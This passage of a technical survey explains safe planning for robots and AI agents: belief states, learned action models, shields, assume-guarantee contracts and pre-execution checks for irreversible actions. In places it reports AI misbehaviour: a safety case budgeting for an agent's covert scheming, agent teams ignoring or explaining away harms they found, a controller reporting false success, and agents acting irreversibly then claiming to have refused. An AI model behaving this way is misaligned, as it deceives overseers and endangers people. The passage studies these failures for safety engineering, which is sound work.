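The robot needs to remember only its belief state to obey a harm constraint of this kind. It may need to remember more for a task that it must complete repeatedly. In one of Rintanen's examples, an agent that observes nothing has two actions and always considers the same three states possible. It keeps returning to the goal if it alternates the actions, but it may never get there if it only repeats one of them. Its belief state never changes, so it also has to remember which action it used last.

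### How hard the search is

Computer scientists classify planning problems by the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them, as a function of the length n of the problem's description. Rintanen (2004) proved the last remaining result in this table in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*.

| Problem | What the agent can observe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Nothing needed; one known initial state and predictable actions | PSPACE-complete: memory polynomial in n |
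| Conditional planning, full observation | Everything | EXP-complete: time exponential in n |
| Conformant planning | Nothing | EXPSPACE-complete: memory exponential in n |
| Contingent planning | Some facts | 2-EXP-complete: time doubly exponential in n |

"Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class. The jump in complexity comes from the number of belief states, which are sets of possible states. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, so five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets. Staying safe forever is in the same class as reaching a goal once, which Rintanen calls possibly surprising.

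*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) describes the safety problem as EXPTIME-complete in the number of states. This sounds easier because the number of states is itself exponential in the number of facts. These results also describe worst cases. The hospital robot's problem has only 15 belief states and takes almost no time to solve, and leaving out facts that have no causal path to the injury keeps such problems small.

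### Why certainty is decidable and a probability threshold is not

A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether the robot can stay safe for ever is decidable for any finite model, because there are finitely many belief states and every round of the calculation except the last removes at least one. The question becomes undecidable if the robot only has to stay safe for ever with probability at least 99.9%. Chatterjee and colleagues list this among the known undecidable problems for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only part of the state.

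A faulty sensor shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that Look is right nine times out of ten, that its errors are independent, and that the robot starts by giving "idle" a probability of 50%. After one report of "idle" the probability is 90%, after two it is 98.8% and after three 99.9%. Each further report of "idle" gives a new probability, so there are infinitely many possible probabilistic beliefs. If the belief state is just the set of possible states, it remains {idle, patient} throughout. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may always have a slightly higher chance of success, and that in general there is no plan length at which an algorithm could stop searching. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, even approximating the best achievable probability is undecidable.

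No algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists that meets the threshold. Engineers can make the question decidable by limiting the length of the run, for instance to one shift. They can also start from a particular plan and check it. If the plan's controller has finite memory and the model is finite, the two together form a Markov chain, and the probability of harm is routine to calculate.

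Another advantage of requiring certainty is that the exact probabilities don't matter. The planner needs to know only which outcomes are possible, so it still gets the right answer if its model puts a pump failure at 1% instead of 3%, but not if the model leaves the failure out. The drawback, as with any worst-case guarantee, is that unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones. With the faulty sensor, the robot has to call the nurse no matter how many times it has looked.

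Much of this literature requires safety with probability 1 rather than in every possible execution. For avoiding harm, the two requirements are equivalent in a finite model, because any harmful execution causes harm after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so its total probability is also positive. They differ for progress, since a gripper that slips at random will eventually pick up the ball with probability 1, although it could in principle keep slipping forever.

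### Learning what actions do from successful plans

So far the planner has known everything that its actions might do. If it knew nothing about Unplug and treated every conceivable effect as possible, it could never use it. Trying the action to find out is no solution when the experiment may injure someone. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, use only records of plans that have already succeeded. Each record lists the state s before an action a and the state s′ after it. From all the records of a, the planner learns

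preconditions of a = every fact that held in all the states s

effects of a = every fact that a changed in at least one record

The learned preconditions include all the real ones, because those held every time the action ran, and usually some unnecessary ones too. A real effect can be missing from the learned effects only if, in every record, the fact already had the value that the effect would give it. That value is then a learned precondition, so the robot will use the action only where the missing effect changes nothing. Stern and Juba prove that every plan made with the learned model runs exactly as predicted in the real world.

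Suppose the first record shows a nurse unplugging an idle trolley with a charged battery by day. From this record alone, the robot may unplug a trolley only if it is idle, its battery is charged and it is daytime. In a second record, a nurse unplugs an idle trolley with a flat battery at night. The planner then drops the conditions about time and battery, and requires only that the trolley is plugged in and idle. No nurse in the records ever unplugged a patient's trolley, so the robot will not unplug one either, even though nobody wrote a rule about patients.

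The method is safe with any number of records. With none, the robot has no actions and does nothing. More records make it more useful, and Stern and Juba give a number that is sufficient:

m ≥ (2 ln d) × |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. If the m records and the new problems are drawn independently from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems. For 10 actions, 20 yes-or-no variables and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,900 records. Doubling the number of variables to 40 raises this to about 13,500, which is less than twice as many.

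"Safe" in this theorem means that the plan works as predicted, not that it is harmless. The harm constraint still has to rule out plans that predictably hurt somebody. The theorem also assumes that the records show every fact and that an action's effects don't depend on the state. The trolley with a backup battery violates the second assumption. Suppose that one record shows a nurse unplugging a patient's device with a charged battery, and another shows a nurse unplugging an idle device with a flat battery, both without harm to anyone. The only conditions the records share are that the trolley is plugged in and nobody is injured, so the learned model permits Unplug in state 2 and predicts no injury.

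*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the approach to effects like this one, which happen only under certain conditions. PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) learns actions with parameters, so records about one trolley also count for others. Later algorithms can also use records with gaps. The simplest applies the learning rules to a fact only if the record includes that fact immediately before and after the action. A gap therefore never removes a precondition, which preserves the guarantee but leaves the robot with fewer usable actions.

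For actions with random outcomes, Juba and Stern (2022) prove in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* that plans made with the learned model will succeed almost as often as the behaviour in the records, or more often. They assume that an action's effects on different facts are independent. This assumption is wrong for a robot that drops a tray, which both breaks the glasses and wets the floor. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, allow such linked effects, and their algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as each action has only a few possible sets of effects. A guarantee relative to the records is much weaker than one that covers every execution. If the people in the records hurt one patient in a thousand, the robot may hurt about one in a thousand too.

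### Events and obstacles outside the robot's control

The state can also change while the agent is carrying out its plan. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020), any set of possible events that don't interfere with each other may happen after each of the agent's actions. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, and a state is safe if events alone can never turn it into a dead end. The agent plans again only in safe states. To get from one safe state to the next, it needs a robust plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever events occur on the way.

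To find robust plans, the planner tracks which facts events might have made true or false by each step. It uses an action only if events could not have made any of its preconditions false. In one test problem, a small underwater vehicle must collect samples while ships pass through the area. The vehicle can cross a ship's path in five steps and the ship needs eight to get there, so the crossing is safe. At another crossing, the ship could arrive before the vehicle is clear, so the vehicle goes behind it.

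Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with three others on six problems of this kind and six in which the agent crosses platforms that shrink and vanish. They ran each method 100 times on each problem.

| Method | Successes with ships, out of 600 | Successes with platforms, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan again when the next action can't run | 441 | 79 |
| Plan again after every event | 413 | 47 |
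| Retreat to a safe state when danger is close | 573 | 563 |
| Robust plans between safe states | 600 | 600 |

They also tried to compute a complete branching plan in advance. The planner solved one of the twelve problems in 987 seconds and timed out on the others after 1,800 seconds.

An agent that starts in a safe state is guaranteed to be in one again after each stretch of its plan, provided that it observes the whole state, the list of events is complete, and experts have described the safe states correctly. The danger in these tests is to the robot, but engineers can protect people in the same way by counting every injury as a dead end. For a patient on the oxygen device, "plugged in" would be a safe state, and the robot could set off for another socket only if it was sure to arrive before the battery ran out, whatever visitors did. If a visitor might block the way indefinitely, the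 robot would have to stay where it was.

Sensors often give only an estimate of where things are, and the usual bell-curve model of their errors gives every position some probability, however small. No path is then safe in every possible state. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, settle for covering nearly all of them. They put a region called a shadow around each obstacle, large enough to contain the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the robot's path stays out of all the shadows, then

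probability of a collision ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

This holds even if the errors are correlated. The algorithm enlarges each shadow until it almost touches the path, so a distant obstacle gets a large shadow and adds very little to the sum. In one example, it certified a risk of 0.0022% with six collision checks per obstacle. Estimating such a small risk by simulation would take a great many runs. With the risk limit set at 0.5%, a planner that uses the method found a path out of a box through the wider of two exits, with a risk of at most 0.26%.

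Replanning can push the total risk above such a limit. Suppose the limit is 30% and the robot chooses a path with risks of 20%, 5% and 5% at three obstacles. After it gets past the first, it switches to a shorter path with risks of 20% and 10% at the other two. Each path is within the limit when the robot chooses it, but the overall risk is up to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. Axelrod and colleagues give 51%, the result of taking a 30% risk twice. To prevent this, they add the risk already taken to the risk still ahead and keep the sum under the limit at all times.

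### Shields for agents that see only part of the state

A planner can also compute the safe belief states once and use them to restrict another agent, such as one that learns by trial and error. A component called a shield tracks the belief state and blocks any action that could lead out of the safe set. In the example with four trolley states, the shield would block Unplug in eight of the 15 belief states.

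*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) shows that such a shield needs no probabilities. Whether the agent can avoid harm and still be sure to reach its goal depends only on which states are possible, so the shield can update its belief state from a graph of the possible transitions. The agent can then learn the probabilities from experience while the shield is in place.

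A shield that only prevents harm might let the agent get stuck. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* therefore distinguishes regions that the agent never has to leave from "productive" ones, where it can also reach its goal with probability 1. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds shields to a planner that simulates many possible futures while the agent acts. The method stores the productive region and checks each action when the planner considers it, rather than listing the permitted actions for every belief state in advance. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds shields out of smaller parts, because the numbers described above make it hard to compute a single shield for a large problem.

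The guarantee holds only if the graph includes every transition that can actually happen. An extra transition only makes the shield more cautious, but a missing one can drop the true state from the belief state. If a later observation fits none of the remaining states, the update returns the empty set, which shows that the model is wrong and that the robot should stop relying on the shield. If the observations happen to fit some other state, the error goes undetected.

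### What caution costs

Suppose 3 in every 100 trolleys that block the corridor have a patient on the device, and half of all batteries are flat. A robot that can't observe anything calls a nurse for all 100. A robot with a reliable Look calls three times, and one that also has ReadGauge calls once or twice. All three robots satisfy the same constraint and differ only in what they can find out. If Look is slightly unreliable, a robot that demands certainty has to call all 100 times again unless it can read the gauge. A nurse who answers every call has less time for patients, a harm the model leaves out.

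Caution also makes planning harder. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) compares models that contain only the minimal preconditions with safe versions that contain more. On some tasks the planner found a plan with the minimal preconditions but ran out of time with the safe ones. Chrpa and colleagues found a different problem. No robust plan crosses three shrinking platforms in a row, so their agent waits in its safe state forever. A branching plan would get the agent across by having it step onto the first platform when it is large enough, then go on if the next two allow it and step back if not. The methods that take a chance sometimes get across too.

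Dropping unlikely states from the belief state would reduce the drawbacks of requiring safety in every possible state, but it would leave only a bound on the probability of harm. Better sensors, more records of successful plans, plans with more branches, and keeping the strictest checks for irreversible actions all reduce these drawbacks without weakening the guarantee.

Waiting can be unsafe, and Rintanen's algorithm treats it like any other action. With the five-minute deadline for clearing the corridor, the algorithm removes every state from which the robot isn't guaranteed to finish in time. If the initial belief state is among them, no safe plan exists, and the engineers have to give the robot another action or sensor before deploying it.

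## Splitting the task without losing the guarantee

Planning over belief states for a whole ward at once takes too much computation, so engineers split large tasks into parts and plan each separately. However, two parts that are each safe alone can still harm somebody when the robot carries out both. A guarantee for the whole task therefore needs a proof that the parts are safe together, as well as a proof for each part.

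### From a task to its actions

Hierarchical planning goes back to the planner NOAH, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) dates to 1975. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a primitive task is an action that the robot can run, and a compound task is one that the planner must break down first. A method for breaking down a compound task lists the subtasks that replace it and any order they must follow. The planner applies methods until only actions remain, then looks for an order in which they can all run.

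For the hospital robot, "clear the corridor" might become "secure the patient" followed by "put the trolley away". The second task would then become Unplug, Move and Park. A method can also have a precondition, such as "the device is idle".

If two subtasks have no fixed order, the planner may mix their actions and undo a condition it has already checked. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) describes a robot that has to ship an order and also carry out maintenance on its loading bay. Shipping requires an open bay, but maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. Under the rules of HDDL, a standard language for such problems, the planner can check that the bay is open, close it and then ship the order through the closed bay. The example's five actions can run in 30 different orders. HDDL allows all 30, although in 11 of them the bay is closed at the start of the shipment or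 of a part of it that also requires an open bay.

Oates gives a way to exclude these orders, with a machine-checked proof. After the planner checks a method's precondition, a lock blocks unrelated actions until the method's first action has run. The lock then opens, so maintenance can still close the bay before the second action. Similarly, if "put the trolley away" starts by releasing the brakes, another subtask could connect a patient before the robot reaches Unplug. To prevent this, engineers should make "the device is idle" a precondition of Unplug itself, not just of the method.

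### When safety carries over to every refinement

A planner can check an abstract plan, made of compound tasks, much faster than a detailed one. A refinement is any sequence of detailed actions that carries out the abstract plan. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives conditions under which conclusions about the abstract plan also hold for its refinements. It translates each abstract action into a small program of detailed actions, and each abstract fact into a detailed condition. In the paper's delivery example, "deliver" becomes unloading the shipment and getting a signature, and "delivered" means unloaded and signed for.

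They call the abstract model sound if it matches every detailed world that the agent considers possible. The translated facts must agree at the start, each abstract action must be able to run exactly when its program can run to the end, and the facts must still agree afterwards. They prove that if a plan can be shown to achieve some condition in a sound abstract model, at least one refinement of the plan achieves it, and so does every other refinement that runs to the end. The planner can also refine the actions one at a time without having to backtrack.

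These results cover the states between abstract actions but not the states inside each program. Suppose the abstract action "change sockets" stands for Unplug, Move and PlugIn. The patient has oxygen before and after it, so the abstract plan looks safe, but the patient has none while the robot is moving the trolley. For a harm constraint that must always hold, safety carries over to every refinement under these conditions:

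- The abstract model is sound.
- Wherever the plan uses an abstract action, every step of that action's program keeps the constraint true.
- While a program is running, no other action breaks the constraint or changes anything that the program relies on.

Each program then starts in a state that the abstract plan predicted, stays safe throughout, and ends in the next predicted state, so the whole run is safe by induction. "Change sockets" fails because of its intermediate states.

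Missing facts cause a further problem because, as Banihashemi and colleagues point out, the refinement may differ from one possible world to another. "Secure the patient" can mean doing nothing if the device is idle, but otherwise it means calling a nurse. As before, a robot that doesn't know whether the device is idle must check first or call a nurse every time.

Outcomes can also be unpredictable. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) shows that if an abstract plan works whatever the environment does, it has a refinement that also works, provided the robot can always complete each abstract action. This assumption would fail if a nurse never answered.

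Language models can now propose how to break down a task. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), a planner that has no method for a task asks ChatGPT for subtasks, then adds a final step that checks whether they produced the task's intended effects. This check would reject subtasks that leave the trolley in the corridor but accept ones that clear the corridor by cutting off a patient's oxygen. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that hierarchical planning was designed for trusted methods and does not by itself determine whether an untrusted agent's breakdown is authorised.

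### Contracts between the parts

Contracts let engineers check parts that different planners or companies have built. Each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption is true. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces this style of proof to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli.

Let a behaviour be a complete record of one run. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and G is the set in which the guarantee holds. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours that are in A are also in G. It owes nothing when the assumption fails, so by convention G also includes every behaviour outside A. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard rule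 for combining two contracts, in which ¬ means "all behaviours not in":

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

When two components' contracts are combined, both guarantees must hold, and the surroundings must satisfy both assumptions except in behaviours that the guarantees already rule out. One component can therefore satisfy the other's assumption. A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Engineers prove that the parts are safe together by showing that the parts' combined contract refines the system's contract, whose guarantee is the harm constraint.

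### Two safe subplans and a blocked fire exit

In another invented example, the hospital robot parks the trolley in a bay beside the passage to a fire exit, and a second planner parks a cleaning machine next to it. The passage is 2.4 metres wide, and 1.2 metres must stay clear. The trolley takes up 0.7 metres and the machine 0.8.

| Parked in the bay | Clear width | Enough for the exit? |
|---|---|---|
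| Trolley only | 1.7 m | Yes |
| Cleaning machine only | 1.6 m | Yes |
| Both | 0.9 m | No |

Each subplan guarantees at least 1.2 metres of clear width. The contracts for the trolley and the machine each assume that the other object is not in the bay. The system's contract guarantees the same width, assuming only that nobody else leaves anything in the passage.

If both machines park in the bay, both assumptions are false, so each subplan has met its contract even though the exit is blocked. This behaviour belongs to G₁ and G₂ but not to A₁ or A₂, so by the rule it falls outside the combined assumption. The system's assumption allows it, so the combined contract assumes more than the system's contract does, and the refinement check fails. The check catches the problem because each contract includes the assumption that the other machine is not in the bay. If the engineers had tested each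 subplan in an otherwise empty passage and recorded only "the exit stays clear", they would have had no assumption to check.

To fix the plan, the engineers could keep the trolley's contract and calculate what it requires of the cleaning machine, using an operation called the quotient. The missing component may rely on the system's assumption and on the guarantees of the fixed components. It must deliver the system's guarantee and keep the fixed components' assumptions true. Here the quotient requires the machine to stay out of the bay, so its planner has to park it elsewhere.

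The contracts don't ensure safety if each one requires its machine to stay out of the bay only while the other does. If both drive in together, neither has broken its contract. It would be circular to argue that the trolley stays out because the machine does and that the machine stays out because the trolley does. The rule for combining contracts gives the guarantee "both stay out or neither does" under the assumption "at least one stays out", which excludes the dangerous case where both drive in.

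One solution is to make one of the guarantees unconditional, as the quotient does. Another is to make each guarantee depend only on what has happened so far. If both machines start outside the bay, and each must stay out for the next step whenever both have stayed out so far, then by induction neither ever enters.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow circular assumptions but check all the agents' contracts together. Like Rintanen's algorithm, theirs repeatedly removes unsafe states. It keeps a joint state only if no contract is broken there, every agent has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions leads to a state it also keeps. If the initial state remains and the contracts together imply the system's safety requirement, the agents stay safe without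 central control while they act. The proof assumes a finite, accurate model of the environment and that each agent can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes.

In one test, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always be able to get back. If its rules had to be safe whatever the others did, it could never enter a doorway, because the others might step off the plates. A contract that keeps them on their plates until the runner reaches its goal lets the runner through. In three of the six test environments, including one with warehouse robots, no set of rules that ignored the other agents' commitments could enforce the safety requirement.

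### A warehouse robot's missing component

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applies the quotient to a simulated warehouse robot that must keep at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. The robot's perception, localisation and drive are fixed, and a language model must supply the controller that sets its speed and turning rate. Perception reports the worker's position within its stated error only if the robot turns slowly enough while the worker is in view. Localisation is accurate at a stop only if the robot has not turned too fast in the previous two seconds. The quotient turns these assumptions into limits on the controller. An ordinary task description covers only the mission, so it omits these limits.

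Of 384 controller designs, the requirement derived from the quotient accepted 12, all of which kept the whole system safe in tests with the fixed components at the limits of their contracts. The mission-only requirement accepted 112, of which 88 were unsafe at the same limits.

One of the unsafe designs passed ordinary testing, completing all 30 standard runs in the full simulator without a violation. Damera and colleagues also tested it in conditions they had searched for, which stayed within every fixed component's contract. It violated the required clearance in 6 of those 22 runs and came within 0.14 metres of the worker. A design chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 metres away in all four of its runs under those conditions. Another controller, which turned too fast for localisation, stopped 0.26 metres from its dock in all nine of its runs while the robot reported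 success.

They prove that any controller meeting the derived requirement makes the whole system safe, provided the fixed components and the worker stay within their contracts. They set some of the contracts' limits slightly above the largest values seen in simulation. For example, the worker's body may approach at up to about 1.5 metres per second, because the fastest limb movement they measured was 1.385 metres per second. If somebody lunged at the robot faster than the contract allows, the proof would not apply.

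*Distributed Model Predictive Control with Connectivity-based Contracts* (2026) uses contracts for groups of moving robots. Each robot receives a region for every future step in its plan and must keep its predicted position inside. The method designs these regions so that robots inside them stay connected by radio, and it uses similar regions to prevent collisions. Each robot can then plan on its own, as long as its plan still fits the regions when shifted forward by one step.

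### Dividing a permitted probability of harm

If some risk is unavoidable, engineers can give each part a share of the total. Let Hᵢ be the event that part i causes harm. Then

P(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(Hₙ)

This is the union bound, which Axelrod and colleagues' limit on collisions also uses. It holds whether or not the events are independent. For two parts, the exact probability of harm is P(H₁) + P(H₂) − P(H₁ and H₂). Leaving out the last term counts the overlap twice, so the sum is never too low. Suppose two parts each have a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing harm. The total chance is 1 in 40,000 if the same power failure causes both harms, and 1 in 20,000 if the two never happen together. The sum, 1 in 20,000, is a valid limit in both cases.

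*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides a risk in this way for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. Its safety case, a structured argument that the agent is safe enough to use, sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that three months of using the agent leads to unacceptable harm, such as a death.

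| Source of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Scheming here means that the agent covertly pursues a goal of its own. The safety case justifies adding the shares by assigning every harm scenario to exactly one branch, according to its dominant cause. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this rule on scenarios with mixed causes. Counting a scenario twice would only make the total too cautious. The danger is that a scenario, such as a malicious employee exploiting an agent that is already scheming, is left out of every branch because it is assumed to belong in another.

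The case next splits scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's own systems, and lists their shares as not yet set. But it gives the software branch a limit of 1 in 40,000, which is the entire scheming budget. If the other branch got the same limit, the total would be 5 in 40,000, or 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the overall limit. All the numbers are targets for a trial of the method, and RobotCorp has yet to gather most of the evidence for them.

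Multiplying failure probabilities, unlike adding them, requires the failures to be independent or nearly so. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous code, together they miss 1 in 10,000 cases only if their failures are independent. If they always miss the same code, they still miss 1 in 100. The RobotCorp case therefore calls for evidence that its automated checking tools don't miss the same dangerous code.

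The union bound also works for contracts. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that a run satisfies its guarantee whenever it satisfies its assumption. If contract i fails with probability at most εᵢ, all the contracts hold together with probability at least 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₙ), and in those runs the proof for the combined system applies. But each bound εᵢ has to hold for the component in its real surroundings. A parking controller tested in an empty bay may fail more often when the cleaning machine is also moving.

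### What happens when AI agents divide the work

Language-model agents often divide a task without formal contracts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The experiments covered five models, with about 30 runs of each model in each arrangement.

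One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, no program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. On the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

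Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they noticed one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. To measure this effect, the researchers estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, then how much of that improvement disappeared after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

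| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out safety requirements for the whole system. It did not make agents test more, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts. The lead alone gave uneven results on two models, and only the lead and the document together worked reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap,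 even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The gain from the group chat was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another language model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested for, found and fixed problems. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it was given each run's final score. In a second programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but testing, finding and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from one company, and the standard for success was a single agent's behaviour, which does not guarantee that harm is avoided. In the fire exit example, a safety lead would have had a reason to look at both parking plans together, but only the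 contract check proves that they conflict.

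## Checking each action before it runs

When a language model writes a plan during a mission, nobody can verify the plan before the mission starts. An execution check avoids this problem by deciding only whether the next action may run, regardless of where the plan came from. Huang and colleagues built such a check for their simulated lunar rover and proved what it guarantees. They call the method asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR) because it requires more evidence for actions that the rover cannot undo than for other actions.

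### The rule for reversible and irreversible actions

In the main example, a breaker on a power unit has tripped. The rover resets it, but it trips again within seconds because a module inside has failed, and the spare in the inventory doesn't work either. A neighbouring unit has working modules, but it is live, and pulling one out permanently damages the connector. Flight rules therefore require permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon for 13 days.

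Existing space software would reset the breaker up to three times, then stop and wait for a new procedure. A planner that acts on unverified assumptions might remove the module before Earth replied, and Earth might then refuse.

AKR checks each action against the knowledge state, its three-valued record of facts. The record starts with only trusted knowledge, and after that only physical measurements can change it. It never includes the inventory or the planner's claims. If the language model outputs that the repair is finished, the mission continues until the sensors confirm it.

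The check applies one of two conditions to each action that the planner proposes:

- A reversible action may run unless the knowledge state marks one of its preconditions false.
- An irreversible action may run only if the knowledge state marks all its preconditions true.

The two conditions differ only when a precondition is unknown. Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two older rules that treat all actions alike, and named each rule after a planner that uses it.

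| Rule | Unknown precondition, reversible action | Unknown precondition, irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (K-replanner) | Sense first | Sense first |
| Optimistic (FF-Replan) | Run | Run |
| AKR | Run, but try each guess only once | Sense first |

If the inventory places a spare in a slot, the rover can reach for it without checking first. If the slot is empty, the rover loses a few seconds and learns that the inventory was wrong. After a failed attempt, AKR requires the rover to sense the doubtful facts before relying on them again. VIRF, the kitchen checker, asks the user whenever its verdict is "unknown", whereas AKR requires an answer only when a mistake would be permanent.

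### Finding the cheapest measurements

Suppose the planner proposes an irreversible action at time t, and U is the set of its unknown preconditions. The check looks for a sequence of sensing actions σ₁, …, σₖ that reveals every fact in U and minimises

c(σ₁) + c(σ₂) + … + c(σₖ)

where c(σ) is the time that σ takes. Each sensing action must also start before its deadline. U is usually small, so the check can try every combination.

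Reading the serial plate on an item takes 5.7 seconds and has no deadline. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds, 300 for the flight controllers' review and 4.27 for the signal each way. If Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send the request by 925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds. Suppose an action needs both a plate reading and permission from Earth, and the time is 612 seconds. If the rover reads the plate first, it can't send the request until 617.7 seconds, which is too late. If it sends the request first, it can still read the plate afterwards, and the total time is the same.

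If no feasible sequence exists, the rover stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. A certified hold identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy could run it during the rest of the mission without guessing, whereas an ordinary halt shows only that the software has run out of instructions.

### Why the planner cannot break the guarantee

The first theorem is that no irreversible action ever starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and whatever the inventory contains. It rests on these assumptions:

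- The trusted starting knowledge is true.
- Each action changes only the facts listed among its effects, and sensing changes nothing.
- The only facts that change by themselves are those that telemetry reports, and none of them changes between a telemetry reading and the action that follows.
- When a sensor gives a definite answer, the answer is right.

The proof shows by induction that the knowledge state is sound, meaning that everything it marks true or false really is so. It is sound at the start because it contains only trusted knowledge. Suppose it is sound at some later moment. There are three ways in which the world or the knowledge state can change next:

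1. The rover senses something. This writes true values into the knowledge state and leaves the world as it was.
2. The rover acts. For each listed effect, the sensors either give a definite answer, which is right, or give none, in which case the fact becomes unknown. An unknown entry cannot be wrong. All other facts stay the same, both in the world and in the knowledge state.
3. Something changes by itself. Telemetry reports the change before the next check, and nothing else happens before the action starts.

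The knowledge state is therefore sound at every check. An irreversible action runs only if the knowledge state marks all its preconditions true, so they are true. The proof does not depend on the planner or the inventory, because neither can write to the knowledge state.

When the planner is a language model, engineers have good reason to run the check outside it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether language-model agents refrain from acting when they should, documents a failure called post-hoc abstention, in which an agent carries out an irreversible action and only then claims to have refused. A check within the model's own reasoning could likewise come after the action.

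The assumption that sensing changes nothing does not always hold. To identify an item in its gripper, the rover puts the item down, reads its plate and picks it up again, and in the simulations it dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts at picking up or placing. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models notice when looking removes an option. The agents could travel back in time once to change a fact, but any record they had already read stayed true, so reading the wrong one locked the fact they needed to change. Four of the five models read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. The time travel is artificial, but a hospital robot may also do damage by tugging at a tube to see where it leads. Engineers should therefore treat any measurement that involves touching something as an action with its own preconditions.

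### What safety costs, and whether the mission ends

The second theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to ensure safety. It covers every policy that decides from the knowledge state and the clock and never runs an irreversible action on an unknown precondition. Any such policy must settle every fact in U before it acts, either by sensing or by running an action whose outcome reveals the fact. Settling U therefore takes at least as long as the fastest feasible combination of these steps. AKR considers only sensing actions, so it reaches the bound whenever no ordinary action could have settled any of the facts.

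In the full simulations, AKR required sensing before an irreversible action 19 times. In 17 cases, the sensing took the minimum time, a single 5.7-second plate reading. In the other two, checking an item in the gripper took more than 150 seconds. This exceeded the bound of 64.7 seconds because an ordinary action could have settled the question sooner.

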